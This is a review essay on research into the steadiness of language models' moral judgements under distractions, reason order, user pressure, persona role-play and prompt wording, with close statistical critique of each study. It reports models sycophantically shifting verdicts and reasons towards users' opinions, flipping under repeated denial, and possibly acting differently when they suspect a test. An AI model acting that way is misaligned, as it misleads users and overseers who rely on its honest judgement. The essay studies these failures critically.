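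Claude Opus 4.6 responded least to relevant remarks. In the AI-agent dilemmas, a new reason in favour of the action shifted its judgement by only 0.15 points on average. In one everyday case, the user found wrongdoing at a holiday resort, then claimed that guards would search every device. Claude replied that the user had "escalated constraints to justify inaction". Tennant and colleagues suggest that Claude may sometimes suspect it is being tested, which would make its steadiness a poor guide to its behaviour with real users.

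Large changes in opposite directions could average out to near zero, and the researchers report no flip rate for the irrelevant remark. Their standard errors do limit how common large changes could be. They averaged each dilemma's scores with and without the remark and compared the 200 pairs. Multiplying a standard error by √200 gives the standard deviation of the changes across dilemmas, which is about 0.09 points for GPT-5.4 Pro and 0.17 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A dilemma's average score can therefore have moved by half a point or more in at most about 3% of cases for GPT-5.4 Pro and 12% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Individual conversations may have varied more, but the remark about the weather clearly did not overturn the models' advice on many dilemmas.

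Tennant and colleagues also call the changes negligible because all of them fall within 0.20 points of zero. That standard is too loose. The effect of the user's opinion never averages more than 0.13 points, so it would also count as negligible, yet they treat it as a serious failure. The sizes of the changes themselves are better evidence of steadiness, since they are much smaller than either figure.

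It is unclear how far this result extends. A cheerful remark about the weather comes in its own message, has no unpleasant content and is easy to ignore. Capital letters made no difference, but they convey emotion only weakly. Shaw and colleagues' stories are a harder test because each describes a vivid experience over several sentences, directly before the question.

### The order of the reasons

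The same four models were much less steady when the user's two reasons changed places. From 13% to 22% of verdicts switched between recommending the action and advising against it, with Gemini 2.5 Pro switching most often, at 22.3%. Giving the reasons in two messages instead of one also switched 10% to 24% of verdicts.

These percentages are not directly comparable to the tiny average changes after the weather remark, because a very small shift can flip a verdict, especially in dilemmas chosen for having no obvious answer. Tennant and colleagues ran each conversation once and report no flip rate for exact repeats, so some of the switches may be noise. *Jagged Judges* (2026), a study of models that act as judges, measures this noise by running the identical prompt ten times.

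Noise can't explain all of the changes, because the models consistently gave more weight to whichever reason came last. Psychologists call this a recency effect. The next table shows its size in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds that an answer scores above any given point on the scale. The last column compares a user who favours the action with one who opposes it. Positive numbers mean a shift towards the later reason or towards the user's opinion.

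| Model | Order, both reasons in one message | Order, reasons in separate messages | User's opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.09 | 0.44 | 0.57 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.02 | 0.51 | 0.62 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.04 | 0.39 | 0.02 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 0.04 | 0.50 | 0.47 |

A shift of 0.5 would raise a 50% chance of a favourable answer to about 62%. All four models show a shift of roughly that size when the reasons come in separate messages, and none shows a significant shift when the reasons come in one message. A user who wants steadier advice could therefore put all the reasons in one message.

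Separate messages change more than the order of the reasons, though. The model gives advice based on the first reason before it sees the second. A person might reasonably assume that a friend who raises an objection after hearing advice thinks the objection is important. Tennant and colleagues note that a user may also raise a consideration late in order to persuade. Still, the model ends up with the same facts either way, and a good adviser should be able to reconsider them all together.

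Healthcare cases show a similar effect of conversation length. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) compares multi-turn and single-turn versions of the same questions for 19 model configurations. When the models had to allocate care between two patients, they chose at random 83% of the time in the multi-turn version and 64% in the single-turn version. Ratings of responsibility for behaviour averaged about 4.4 out of 5 in the multi-turn version and 4.0 in the single-turn version. The authors conclude that the format does not create or inflate their main patterns, since the most common answers stayed the same. But a difference of 19 percentage points in random choices is large for a format change that adds no moral information.

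The two Gemini models provide limited evidence on whether newer models are steadier. Gemini 3.1 Pro is a generation newer than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but its average shifts were slightly larger for order in separate messages, the user's opinion and the weather. These differences are too small to show that the newer model is worse, and they don't suggest that it is better.

### Moving towards the user's opinion

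Sycophancy means moving an answer towards what the user seems to want. To test this, Tennant and colleagues scripted the model's first reply as "Well, what do you think you should do?" and had the user answer that they should, or should not, take the action. GPT-5.4 Pro and both Gemini models then moved towards the user's opinion by an average of 0.04 to 0.13 points on a two-point scale. The paper's figure of "up to 6.5%" is 0.13 as a share of that scale, not the percentage of verdicts that flipped. On individual dilemmas the shift reached 1.5 points, enough to turn firm advice against an action into firm advice for it.

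Claude Opus 4.6's judgements did not shift significantly towards the user's view. It was also the model least likely to accept new facts, so part of its resistance may be a general tendency not to change its answers. That tendency has limits, because the order of the reasons did affect its judgements.

Whether a small shift towards the user's view is a fault depends on what the user wanted. In a dilemma with two defensible answers, a counsellor might reasonably give some weight to the client's view, because the client has to live with the choice and may know things they haven't mentioned. That defence holds if the model's answer makes clear that it defers to the user, but not if it presents the user's preference as the stronger moral case.

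Tennant and colleagues call this second possibility moral deliberative sycophancy, in which a model adjusts its reasons as well as its verdict to suit the user. In their sweatshop example, the user had said that they should buy the cheap goods, and Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended buying them partly because the user "already feel[s] that buying them is the most practical choice". In other conversations, it told a user that the constraints removed their guilt about sweatshops, and advised an artist who needed an ordinary job to think of it as a "patron".

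To look for this more widely, the researchers had a language model flag statements that seemed to rationalise the user's view. Such statements were more common when the user had given an opinion, especially in the next reply, and the models that moved most towards the user made more of them. The evidence that models adjust their reasons is still weaker than the evidence that they adjust their verdicts. The instructions told the flagging model to count phrases like "Since you have decided to proceed" as rationalising, but a model could say that while giving good practical help. The flagging model also found rationalising language when the user had given no opinion. A more direct test would compare the reasons in matched conversations to see whether a consideration gains or loses importance when the user changes sides.

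A model can become less sensitive to the order of options without becoming much less sycophantic. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), researchers trained a model on moral arguments with rewards the model itself supplied. On the ambiguous MoralChoice cases, reversing the options flipped 14.3% of the model's verdicts before training and 6.6% afterwards. Its rate of moral sycophancy, measured by whether it sided with the narrator when each party to a dispute told the story, barely changed, from 45.3% to 44.0%.

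Putting four carefully chosen examples in the untrained model's prompt worked better, with 2.1% of verdicts flipping and sycophancy at 26.8%. Four random examples also reduced flips to 4.3% but left sycophancy at 48.8%. A developer who tested only the order of the options would have judged all three methods successful.

### One thousand cases with added noise

In the third study, *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (July 2026), Kilov, Guyot and colleagues return to whether models notice what matters. They introduce MORPH-1K, a test of 1,000 short cases that GPT-5.4 wrote to cover personal, professional and wider social problems. In one case, Anika Patel wants to use a paid agency in place of a family ritual for sharing out the care of elderly relatives.

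The researchers added three kinds of noise:

- **Emotional stories.** These are Shaw and colleagues' 30 stories, including the one about the drunk man at the station.
- **Irrelevant details.** GPT-5.4 added details within the case itself. In the Patel case a clock ticks, chairs creak and a spoon taps a glass.
- **Earlier conversations.** The model sees an unrelated exchange between a user and a chatbot before the case, for instance about designing a picture of a scene from the Bible.

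Two experts checked 30 of the cases with added details and agreed almost completely that the details were irrelevant. The Patel example is less clear, because one added detail is that Anika works as a nurse, which could well matter in a dispute about who should care for ageing relatives.

The researchers asked the models to list all the morally relevant features of the case rather than give a verdict. They collected three lists for each version and combined them. They then compared the features from the clean and noisy versions using an embedding model, which turns text into a series of numbers representing its meaning. They measured how close two features were by cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two series point in the same direction and lower when they diverge. For each feature, the program found the closest match in the other list, and the final score is the average similarity of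 these matches.

A similarity of 0.85 is hard to interpret without a baseline, because any two lists of moral features have a good deal in common. The researchers therefore made 500 random pairs of cases from different subjects and measured how similar a model's lists were for the two cases in each pair. They call the average the model's floor. If a noisy case scored no higher than this, the model's list for it would be no more like its list for the clean version than like its list for an unrelated case.

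| Model | Average similarity, clean and noisy | Floor | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.855 | 0.60 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.853 | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.853 | 0.61 | 0.24 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 0.850 | 0.69 | 0.16 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.849 | 0.57 | 0.28 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.834 | 0.58 | 0.25 |
| GLM 5.1 | 0.824 | 0.64 | 0.18 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 0.803 | 0.63 | 0.17 |

All eight models score well above their floors with every kind of noise. Kilov and colleagues conclude that the content of the lists stayed stable, and they present this result as more optimistic than their own earlier one and that of Shaw and colleagues.

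This floor differs from the noise floor discussed earlier, which measures how much a model's answers vary when nothing has changed. MORPH-1K's floor shows how low the similarity could go, but the study gives no figure for how high it could go. Suppose two lists for the same clean case normally score 0.90 and a feature with no real counterpart scores 0.60. If noise replaced one feature in six, the average would be (5 × 0.90 + 0.60)/6, or 0.85. But if two lists for the same clean case normally score 0.85, the same average would mean that the noise had no effect. The researchers could have measured the normal score by comparing the three lists they had for every clean case with one another.

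The results for different stories partly fill this gap. Similarity scores for negative and neutral stories differed by no more than 0.008 for any model. An unpleasant mood therefore seems to add almost nothing to any effect that extra text may have on the lists.

The number of features did differ significantly between clean and noisy versions in 34 of the 40 combinations of model and noise. But with 1,000 cases, even a tiny difference can be statistically significant, and the paper does not give the size or direction of the changes. Kilov and colleagues think the models were mostly dividing the same content into more or fewer items, but they accept that their measure may be too coarse to detect real moral changes.

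They also tested Qwen2.5-0.5B, a 2024 model with about half a billion parameters. Its scores were much lower, and several were around or below 0.61, the average floor of the eight main models. This shows that the measure can produce a bad result. It is weaker evidence that noise disturbs small models more, because such a model might produce very different lists even if it read the same clean case twice. Among the eight main models, the leading commercial ones have no obvious advantage. Gemma 4 31B, an open model with 31 billion parameters, scored almost the same as Claude Opus 4.6 and exceeded its own floor by a slightly larger margin.

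### Stable features and stable verdicts

The two studies by Kilov's group used different tasks, which may explain why they seem to disagree about whether models can find moral features among irrelevant details. In *Discerning What Matters* the researchers removed morally loaded language, but for MORPH-1K they gave preference to cases whose wording scored highest for moral content. The Patel case ends with the question of whether respecting family structures is "an obligation in itself", which more or less states the moral issue. A model can find the relevant features there despite irrelevant details such as a ticking clock.

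People in the earlier study also judged whether a list was good, whereas the MORPH-1K score measures only whether it stayed the same. A model that missed the same important feature in both versions would score well on MORPH-1K, and so would one that listed "honesty, fairness and harm" for every case. Haas and colleagues call a broader version of this worry the facsimile problem. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) explains that a model may imitate the surface of moral reasoning without having stable commitments.

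MORPH-1K used the same stories as Shaw and colleagues, so the stories can't explain why the results differ. Differences between the models can explain some of it. Shaw and colleagues mainly tested three small models and GPT-4.1, whereas the MORPH-1K models came out between February and April 2026 and ran with reasoning set to high. The question may matter too. Straight after the story, Shaw and colleagues asked what "you" would do. In MORPH-1K, the model reads the emotional story, then a request for the morally relevant features "in the following story", then the case. That wording excludes the emotional story.

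The most important difference is between the features a model lists and the verdict it reaches. In the case of Dana and the scratched bicycle, suppose a model lists the colleague's right to know and the triviality of the damage, both with and without the story about rotten fish. Without the story, it gives the right to know 60% of the weight and advises Dana to own up. With the story, it gives the right to know 45% and advises her to say nothing. The similarity is still 1 because the lists are identical, even though the verdict has changed.

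Something like this may have happened in Shaw and colleagues' experiments, where the mix of values in the models' explanations barely changed even when their verdicts did. MORPH-1K therefore doesn't contradict those results, but it makes it less likely that recent models change their verdicts because an unpleasant story stops them from identifying what is at stake.

Tennant and colleagues measured verdicts in four recent models, two of which, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, are also in MORPH-1K. Their results make it more likely that frontier models ignore irrelevant material when giving verdicts too, but only when that material is a cheerful remark that is easy to set aside. None of these three studies tested whether the unpleasant stories change a 2026 frontier model's answer about what someone should do. That experiment would take little work, since the stories and the cases already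 exist. There also appears to be no published test of irrelevant distractions on any model released after July 2026, and the newest frontier models tested are from the spring of that year.

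## Within one model family, does size make judgements steadier?

In most families of open models, the larger ones are better at keeping their judgements when a user repeatedly tells them they are wrong. This pattern does not appear when the disturbance is a tick or cross drawn on an image, which is closer to a distraction. Both findings come mainly from a 2026 vision-language study by Liu and colleagues, which included models of up to 38 billion parameters. Shaw and colleagues found no consistent trend with size, but their comparison stopped at about 4 billion parameters.

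### What a family holds constant

Ideally, researchers would train one model at several sizes and change nothing else. Comparing models within a family is the closest available alternative, because developers usually give a family's small and large models similar data, designs and training methods. Several other things can still change with size, as three of the families that Liu and colleagues tested show.

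Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL models differ in post-training, the later stage in which a developer teaches a model how to respond to people, as well as in size. The 3B, 7B and 72B versions (B stands for billion parameters) came out in January 2025, and the 32B version followed on 24 March (Willison, 2025, *Qwen2.5-VL-32B*). The Qwen team had trained the 32B version further with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for answers that score well, and advertised its responses as "more aligned with human preferences". Any difference between the 7B and 32B models could therefore come from this extra training. The 72B model would have made a fairer comparison with the 3B and 7B models, but Liu and colleagues ran everything on a single graphics processor and tested nothing above 38B.

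Versions within one family can differ in their underlying language model as well as in size. In LLaVA 1.6, the 7B and 13B versions use Vicuna as their language model, and the 34B version uses a different one.

The third complication is that a model may not use all of its parameters at once. A "mixture of experts" model contains many alternative components and sends each token, or small piece of text, through only a few of them. Promptfoo, a company that makes tools for testing AI systems, lists one Qwen3-VL model in the study as "30B-A3B", meaning it has 30 billion parameters in total but activates only about 3 billion for each token. It is the largest of the four Qwen3-VL models by total parameters, but falls between the 2B and the 4B by active parameters.

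### Ticks, crosses and a stubborn user

Liu and colleagues took their cases from *MORALISE*, a benchmark that several of them helped build. It consists of real photographs paired with short texts, each pair labelled by human experts. The study used 2,566 pairs, while the version presented at a machine-learning conference in 2026 has 2,481. The cases cover 13 topics in three domains: personal (integrity and sanctity), interpersonal (such as care and fairness) and societal (such as justice and liberty). The models had to reply with one letter, A for "not morally wrong" or B for "morally wrong".

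The researchers then tried to change the model's verdicts in five ways. In the mildest, they drew a tick or a cross in the bottom right corner of the image. In another, which they call user denial, a simulated user rejected the model's verdict up to five times. The other three gave the model misleading material, such as an invented background that seemed to justify the behaviour.

Across all 23 models and five methods, an average of 40.3% of verdicts flipped. This average is a poor measure of how well the models ignore distractions, because it mixes mild disturbances with severe ones. Ticks and crosses flipped about 12% of verdicts on average, and user denial flipped nearly 60%.

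The next table gives flip rates for the personal domain, with each family's models in order of total size.

| Family and release date | Sizes (billions) | Flips after a tick or cross (%) | Flips after user denial (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.5, October 2023 | 7, 13 | 1.9, 9.1 | 90.9, 75.3 |
| LLaVA 1.6, early 2024 | 7, 13, 34 | 0.5, 17.7, 8.6 | 97.8, 69.1, 16.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, January–March 2025 | 3, 7, 32 | 24.5, 21.2, 5.6 | 70.6, 78.8, 89.2 |
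| Gemma 3, March 2025 | 4, 12, 27 | 12.6, 4.6, 7.0 | 80.4, 72.0, 90.6 |
| InternVL3, April 2025 | 2, 8, 14, 38 | 19.4, 16.1, 5.6, 7.0 | 51.6, 29.6, 23.9, 13.7 |
| InternVL3.5, August 2025 | 4, 8, 14, 38 | 6.7, 15.9, 4.3, 15.3 | 69.1, 35.8, 32.0, 14.8 |
| Qwen3-VL, October 2025 | 2, 4, 8, 30 | 19.6, 13.7, 8.1, 21.5 | 83.9, 61.3, 55.1, 71.2 |

The three domains differ little, by at most four points on average under every kind of disturbance, though Liu and colleagues stress that societal cases are the most fragile. The changes with size are also much the same in each domain.

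### Ticks and crosses by size

In three families, the symbols changed the larger models' judgements less often. The flip rate fell from 24.5% at 3B to 5.6% at 32B in Qwen2.5-VL, from 19.4% at 2B to 7.0% at 38B in InternVL3, and from 12.6% at 4B to 7.0% at 27B in Gemma 3.

In the other four families, the largest model flipped more often than the smallest. The two LLaVA families are weak evidence that steadiness declines with size, since their 7B models seem to ignore the symbols mainly because they process images badly. The InternVL3.5 result is harder to dismiss. Its flip rate rises, falls and rises again by around ten points each time as the models grow.

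These swings are too large to be explained by which cases the researchers happened to use. The percentages for the separate topics imply that the personal domain has about 370 cases, so a flip rate near 5% is typically off by about one point and a flip rate near 20% by about two. The rise from 5.6% to 7.0% between the two largest InternVL3 models could easily be chance. The rise from 4.3% to 15.3% between the 14B and 38B models is too large to be chance, but it might come from a difference in training rather than size.

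Qwen3-VL's flip rate fell steadily from 2B to 8B and then jumped to 21.5% in the 30B model. But the 30B model has only 3 billion active parameters, close to the 2B model, which flipped at nearly the same rate (19.6%). If we count active parameters, the family improves fairly regularly with size. Neither way of counting is simply correct, because the inactive parameters still hold things the model has learned. However, a reader who sees only "30B" in a graph would conclude that Qwen3-VL gets worse at large sizes, based entirely on a model that does about as much computation per token as the smallest ones.

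Another study of the same family suggests that steadiness improves with size. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, gave models moral dilemmas either as text or as a picture, in the style of a sandbox video game, that contained the text. In one set, the model had to decide whether to sacrifice some people to save others, and the researchers varied the ratio of lives saved to lives lost from 1:10 to 10:1. When they read the dilemma as text, most models became more willing to make the sacrifice as the ratio rose, but many responded much less to the ratio when they saw the dilemma as a picture.

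In the picture version, for example, the 8B Qwen3-VL model hardly distinguished between saving one person and saving five. The 32B model, which uses all of its parameters for every token, behaved more consistently across text and pictures. Yang and colleagues suggest that scale "can partially bridge this cognitive gap". Two models are too few to establish that, and turning a text into a picture both changes the framing and adds visual detail. Still, the comparison fits the view that active parameters matter in Qwen3-VL.

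Yang and colleagues also found that LLaVA 1.6 34B almost never acted in the text version but almost always acted in the picture version, whatever the ratio. The same model changed only 8.6% of its verdicts after a tick or a cross and 16.7% after user denial, so steadiness against one kind of disturbance doesn't guarantee steadiness against another.

Ticks and crosses are also an imperfect example of a distraction. They have no bearing on whether the behaviour in a photograph is wrong, but they suggest an answer, and a model that follows the tick may have taken it for part of the question. Adding a neutral symbol, such as a blue circle, would separate the effect of the hint from the effect of a cluttered image, but Liu and colleagues report no such test. They also report only flips, so the larger models' probabilities could shift as much as the smaller models' and produce fewer flips because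 their initial verdicts were firmer.

### User denial by size

Under user denial, the largest model flipped less often than the smallest in five of the seven families, and in some of them the difference was large. The flip rate fell from 51.6% at 2B to 13.7% at 38B in InternVL3, from 69.1% at 4B to 14.8% at 38B in InternVL3.5, and from 97.8% at 7B to 16.7% at 34B in LLaVA 1.6.

Liu and colleagues emphasise Qwen2.5-VL, Qwen3-VL and Gemma 3, where they find that the bigger models often give in more easily, and propose that added capacity may make models more sycophantic. For Qwen3-VL, this finding again depends on the 30B model, which flipped more often than the 4B and 8B models but less often than the 2B. If the models are ordered by active parameters, which puts the 30B between the 2B and the 4B, the flip rate falls steadily from 83.9% to 71.2%, 61.3% and 55.1%.

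The decline in Gemma 3 may come from how the researchers count flips. In their procedure, the user keeps objecting until the model "switches from the ground truth", which suggests that only changes from a correct verdict count as flips. If so, a model that judges 84% of clean cases correctly cannot have a flip rate above 84%, and a more accurate model has more verdicts that can flip.

The results for Qwen3-VL 2B support this interpretation. On 12 of the 13 topics, user denial produced the same flip rate as another disturbance, in which the researchers wrote a false opening for the model's own answer. The most likely reason is that both disturbances overturned nearly every verdict that could count as a flip.

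In Gemma 3 4B, the false opening flipped 83.1% of personal verdicts, so at least that share could flip. Denial flipped 80.4%, which may be as much as 97% of the verdicts that could flip (80.4/83.1). The 27B model's higher rate of 90.6% may therefore merely reflect more correct answers on the clean cases. Both models changed their verdicts almost every time, and the figures can't show which was worse.

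Qwen2.5-VL did get worse with size under denial, even after allowing for this. At least 88.4% of the 3B model's verdicts could flip, so denial overturned at most 80% of those (70.6/88.4). For the 32B model, it overturned at least 89.2% of those that could flip. But the 32B model also had extra reinforcement learning to please human raters, which is an obvious alternative explanation for the difference. No one has tested the model before and after that training.

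The wording of the denial also affects what these figures mean. In the example that Liu and colleagues print, the user says "You must answer that it is not morally wrong", which is an order with no argument. The model can reply only with A or B, so it cannot comply and also say that it disagrees. A person under the same constraint might also give the demanded letter without changing their opinion. Most of the flips came in the first two rounds, which fits a model that follows orders better than one that gradually gives in to repeated pressure.

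Newer models were not reliably steadier than older ones of similar size. Under denial, InternVL3.5 flipped more often than InternVL3 at 8B, 14B and 38B, by between one and eight percentage points. But Qwen3-VL 8B flipped less often than its closest predecessor, Qwen2.5-VL 7B, at 55.1% compared with 78.8%. After ticks and crosses, the two Qwen models flipped 8.1% and 21.2% of the time.

Liu and colleagues conclude that moral robustness is not a by-product of larger or newer models. Their data clearly support this if it means that a buyer can't assume the larger model will be steadier. Their abstract also describes a trade-off in which models that follow instructions better are easier to persuade, but the size comparisons offer little support for it. Only Qwen2.5-VL shows a clear loss with size under denial, while both InternVL families show large gains.

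### What three or four sizes can prove

Suppose size has no effect and the flip rates in a family are in random order. Three models have six possible orders (3 × 2 × 1), so the flip rate will fall at every step from the smallest model to the largest one time in six by chance. It will either rise at every step or fall at every step one time in three. With two models, it will fall half of the time. With four, there are 24 possible orders, so it will fall at every step one time in 24.

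Liu and colleagues have one family with two sizes, three with three and three with four. By chance alone, we should expect about 1.1 of the seven families to improve at every step:

1/2 + 3 × 1/6 + 3 × 1/24 ≈ 1.1

If size made no difference, we should expect as many model families to get worse at every step up in size as to improve at every step. For ticks and crosses, one family improves at every step (Qwen2.5-VL) and one gets worse at every step (LLaVA 1.5), which is almost exactly what chance would produce.

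For user denial, four families improve with every increase in size and one gets worse. If the families were independent, four or more improvements would occur by chance about 0.8% of the time. They are not fully independent, because the two LLaVA families share a design, as do the two InternVL families, and a lesson one developer learned about training larger models could improve both of its families. The calculation also counts every difference equally, however small. With those reservations, the evidence suggests that larger open models do tend to resist this kind of pressure better, at least between 2 and 38 billion parameters.

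To settle the effect of size, researchers would need to test models of more sizes, preferably all trained in the same way by one developer. With ten times as many photographs, Liu and colleagues could measure each model's flip rate more precisely, but they would still have only three Gemma models to compare.

### Pressure from experts and majorities

In the text-only study *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, Kim and Flanigan (2026) asked nine models moral and factual questions with two possible answers. They then added a claim that experts, or most people, favoured one of the answers, without giving any reason. They varied the strength of the claim and collected 972,000 responses.

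The moral questions came from ETHICS, a benchmark with labelled answers about everyday morality, justice, duties and virtues. The table shows how often a strong claim made a model abandon a moral answer that matched the benchmark's label.

| Series | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 1B: 11.5% | 3B: 67.9% |
| Llama 3.1 | 8B: 38.2% | 70B: 10.4% |
| Qwen3 | 14B: 43.4% | 32B: 36.0% |
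| GPT-4o | Mini: 68.2% | Full: 13.1% |

Kim and Flanigan found almost no correlation (+0.03) between models' accuracy on factual questions, their measure of capability, and resistance to misleading pressure on moral ones. They infer that scaling alone is unlikely to make models more resistant. However, when models from the same series are compared, the larger one was steadier in three of four comparisons, and by a wide margin in Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o. GPT-4o mini is presumably the smaller of the two GPT-4o models.

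Llama 3.2 1B is the exception. It switched away from 67.9% of its correct answers on the factual questions, so it isn't generally resistant to pressure. It may have looked steady on the moral questions because it tended to pick the same letter regardless of their content.

The benchmark's labels are a bigger worry. All nine models agreed with them only 48% to 53% of the time, which is no better than random guessing. GPT-4o scored 48.6%, which looks far too low for a test made up mostly of everyday moral questions. The researchers may have made a mistake when they converted the benchmark into pairs of options.

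This matters for the paper's main finding, that models follow helpful and misleading pressure about equally often on moral questions (36.8% and 37.1%) but are more selective on factual ones. If the labels are unrelated to the models' answers, "helpful" and "misleading" pressure are effectively the same, and the two rates should match. The comparison between sizes is less affected because it depends only on how often a model gives up its answer when contradicted. Like user denial, this comparison measures resistance to social pressure, not to distraction.

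### Playing a character

*Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (Costa, Alves and Vicente, 2025) compares commercial models. The study, first released in November 2025 and since revised, covers 15 models in six families: Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, GPT, Grok and Llama. The researchers had each model play 100 characters and answer the Moral Foundations Questionnaire as each one. Psychologists use this questionnaire to measure how much people care about harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. It has 30 scored questions, each with answers from 0 to 5. Each model answered every question ten times per character, giving 30,000 answers per model.

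The study has two measures. What it calls moral robustness is how consistently a model answers the same question as the same character. The researchers take the standard deviation of the ten ratings, average it over all questions and characters to get σ̄, and define

robustness = 1/σ̄

The second measure, moral susceptibility, is how much a model's answers change from one character to another. For each question, the researchers calculate each character's average rating and take the standard deviation of those averages. They then average these standard deviations over the questions. With only two characters, whose average ratings on a question were 2 and 4, that question's standard deviation would be 1.

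Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 107.7 for robustness and DeepSeek V3 scored 3.3, a 33-fold difference. The gap looks smaller in rating points, with an average standard deviation of about 0.01 for Claude and 0.31 for DeepSeek. We would see DeepSeek's figure if one rating in every set of ten differed from the others by a point, and Claude's if that happened in about one set in 34.

This measure mostly reflects sampling noise, since nothing is changed between the ten runs. It therefore doesn't test whether a judgement survives irrelevant changes. It also depends on temperature, which Costa and colleagues set at 0.1, and it grows without limit as the temperature approaches 0. All the models in the vision-language study ran at temperature 0, so even those that changed over 90% of their verdicts under denial would count as perfectly robust by this measure.

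Costa and colleagues calculate that model family accounts for 96% of the variance in the logarithm of this kind of robustness. Within families, size made no systematic difference, as the next table shows. The companies keep many of these sizes secret, so the researchers ranked the models within each series. The table leaves out DeepSeek V3 and V3.1, which they also ranked, because those are successive versions rather than different sizes.

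| Series, smaller to larger | Robustness | Susceptibility |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 (Haiku, Sonnet) | 92.0, 107.7 | 0.75, 0.75 |
| Gemini 2.5 (Flash Lite, Flash) | 27.7, 10.0 | 0.81, 1.04 |
| GPT-4o (Mini, full) | 12.9, 9.8 | 0.66, 0.79 |
| GPT-4.1 (Nano, Mini, full) | 12.3, 11.3, 14.5 | 0.72, 0.83, 0.82 |
| Grok 4 (Fast, full) | 3.3, 3.3 | 0.92, 0.77 |
| Llama 4 (Scout, Maverick) | 4.6, 4.4 | 0.67, 0.71 |

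The larger Claude model has a higher robustness score than the smaller one, but the difference is within the margin of error. The larger Gemini model is clearly less consistent than the smaller one. Costa and colleagues infer that post-training determines robustness, because robustness differs so much between companies. Their results fit that explanation, but companies also differ in their data, model designs and computer systems, and the study can't separate the effects of these from the effects of post-training.

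The evidence that larger models are more susceptible has weakened since the study first appeared. In the 2025 abstract, the researchers reported a "clear within-family size effect", with larger models' judgements changing more from character to character. In the revised version, they call the tendency mild, and Grok 4 clearly goes against it. Susceptibility rises by an average of 0.056 points with each step up in size (standard error 0.035), and a trend at least that strong would appear by chance about 15% of the time.

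Even a firm finding that larger models are more susceptible to assigned characters would not show that they are easier to distract, because an assigned character is an instruction and the model is supposed to change its answers. A model asked to answer as a strict retired colonel and then as a teenage anarchist has failed at the task if it gives authority the same importance both times. Higher susceptibility may therefore mean better acting, which would be unsurprising in a larger model. To test for distraction, a researcher would have to mention the colonel without asking the model to play him. For example, the user could say that they had just finished a novel about such a man and then ask for the model's own view.

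## Are larger models less swayed by wording and framing?

Larger open models probably change their moral verdicts less often when someone rewords or reformats a question, though the evidence comes mainly from two Llama models from 2024. When the new wording also adds something that may matter morally, such as a family tie, larger models' verdicts have shifted at least as much as those of small ones. Studies of commercial models provide little evidence about the effect of size.

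### One prompt in sixteen versions

In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) tested Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters on the same cases. The cases follow the Moral Machine, an experiment in which people decide whom a self-driving car should spare when its brakes fail. In one case, the car can either drive on and kill three elderly pedestrians crossing on a red light, or swerve into a barrier and kill its three passengers.

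The researchers kept the cases fixed and changed the prompt in ways that should make no difference. They used the original prompt and seven variants, each with two kinds of labels ("Case 1" and "Case 2", or "(A)" and "(B)"), for 16 versions in total. The table shows how often an answer differed from the answer to the original prompt. The prompts use "Case 1" and "Case 2" in every row except the one on new labels.

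| Change to the prompt | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Double bars between sections | 28.2% | 10.9% |
| Triple hash signs between sections | 28.5% | 11.4% |
| Instruction phrased as a question | 30.2% | 11.3% |
| "Better for you" in place of "better for autonomous driving" | 36.0% | 13.9% |
| Order never to start the answer with "I" | 34.1% | 11.7% |
| New labels, (A) and (B) | 36.4% | 19.8% |
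| Scenarios in reverse order | 43.1% | 19.3% |
| Labels in reverse order | 38.8% | 36.7% |

The 70B model was steadier than the 8B model in every row, and in six of the eight it changed its answer less than half as often. It gave the same answer to all 16 versions in 12.6% of cases, compared with 1.3% for the 8B model. Even a fairly steady model would rarely give 16 matching answers. One that gave its usual answer 88% of the time, independently on each version, would do so in only about 13% of cases (0.88<sup>16</sup>).

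Size may not fully explain the difference. The 70B model belongs to a later release, Llama 3.1, and Oh and Demberg did not test the 8B version of that release. They also sampled answers with some randomness (temperature 0.6) and do not report how often each model's answer changes when the same prompt is repeated. A model that picks its usual answer 83% of the time would give different answers on two runs in 28% of cases, and one that picks it 94% of the time would do so in 11%. Those figures are close to how often the two models' answers changed when only the separators were changed. The 8B model may therefore be more erratic in general rather than more sensitive to formatting, though a user would get less consistent answers from it either way.

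The 70B model's advantage holds except when the labels are reversed, with "Case 2" listed first and "Case 1" second. A model that still chose the first scenario but mistakenly wrote "Case 1" would be counted as changing its answer, so some of the 36.7% may be labelling errors. With (A) and (B) in reverse order, both Llama models changed about half of their answers.

Mistral 7B, a small model, changed only 6% to 12% of its answers after the first five changes in the table, about as few as the 70B model. But it changed 78% when the scenarios swapped places, and only 10% when the labels did. Oh and Demberg attribute this to a preference for one label, but a preference for one position on the page fits the figures better, because a model that preferred one label would have changed its answers in both tests. With either preference, Mistral was steady under the first five changes largely because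 its answers depended little on who would die.

### Preferences created by labels

A habit of choosing one label can also look like a moral preference. In *The moral machine experiment on large language models*, Takemoto (2024) used automatically generated cases of this kind to compare models' preferences with people's. Models and people both broadly favoured humans over pets and larger groups over smaller ones, though Llama 2 and PaLM 2 differed from people in other ways.

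Oh and Demberg repeated the experiment with Llama 2 7B and got almost identical results, including apparent preferences for saving men, older people and people of high status. They then noticed that the program had linked "Case 1" with these groups in about three-quarters of the relevant cases, so a model that leaned towards "Case 1" would seem to value them more. When they changed the labels to (A) and (B), Llama 2 almost always chose (B) or gave no valid answer, and nearly all of its apparent preferences reversed.

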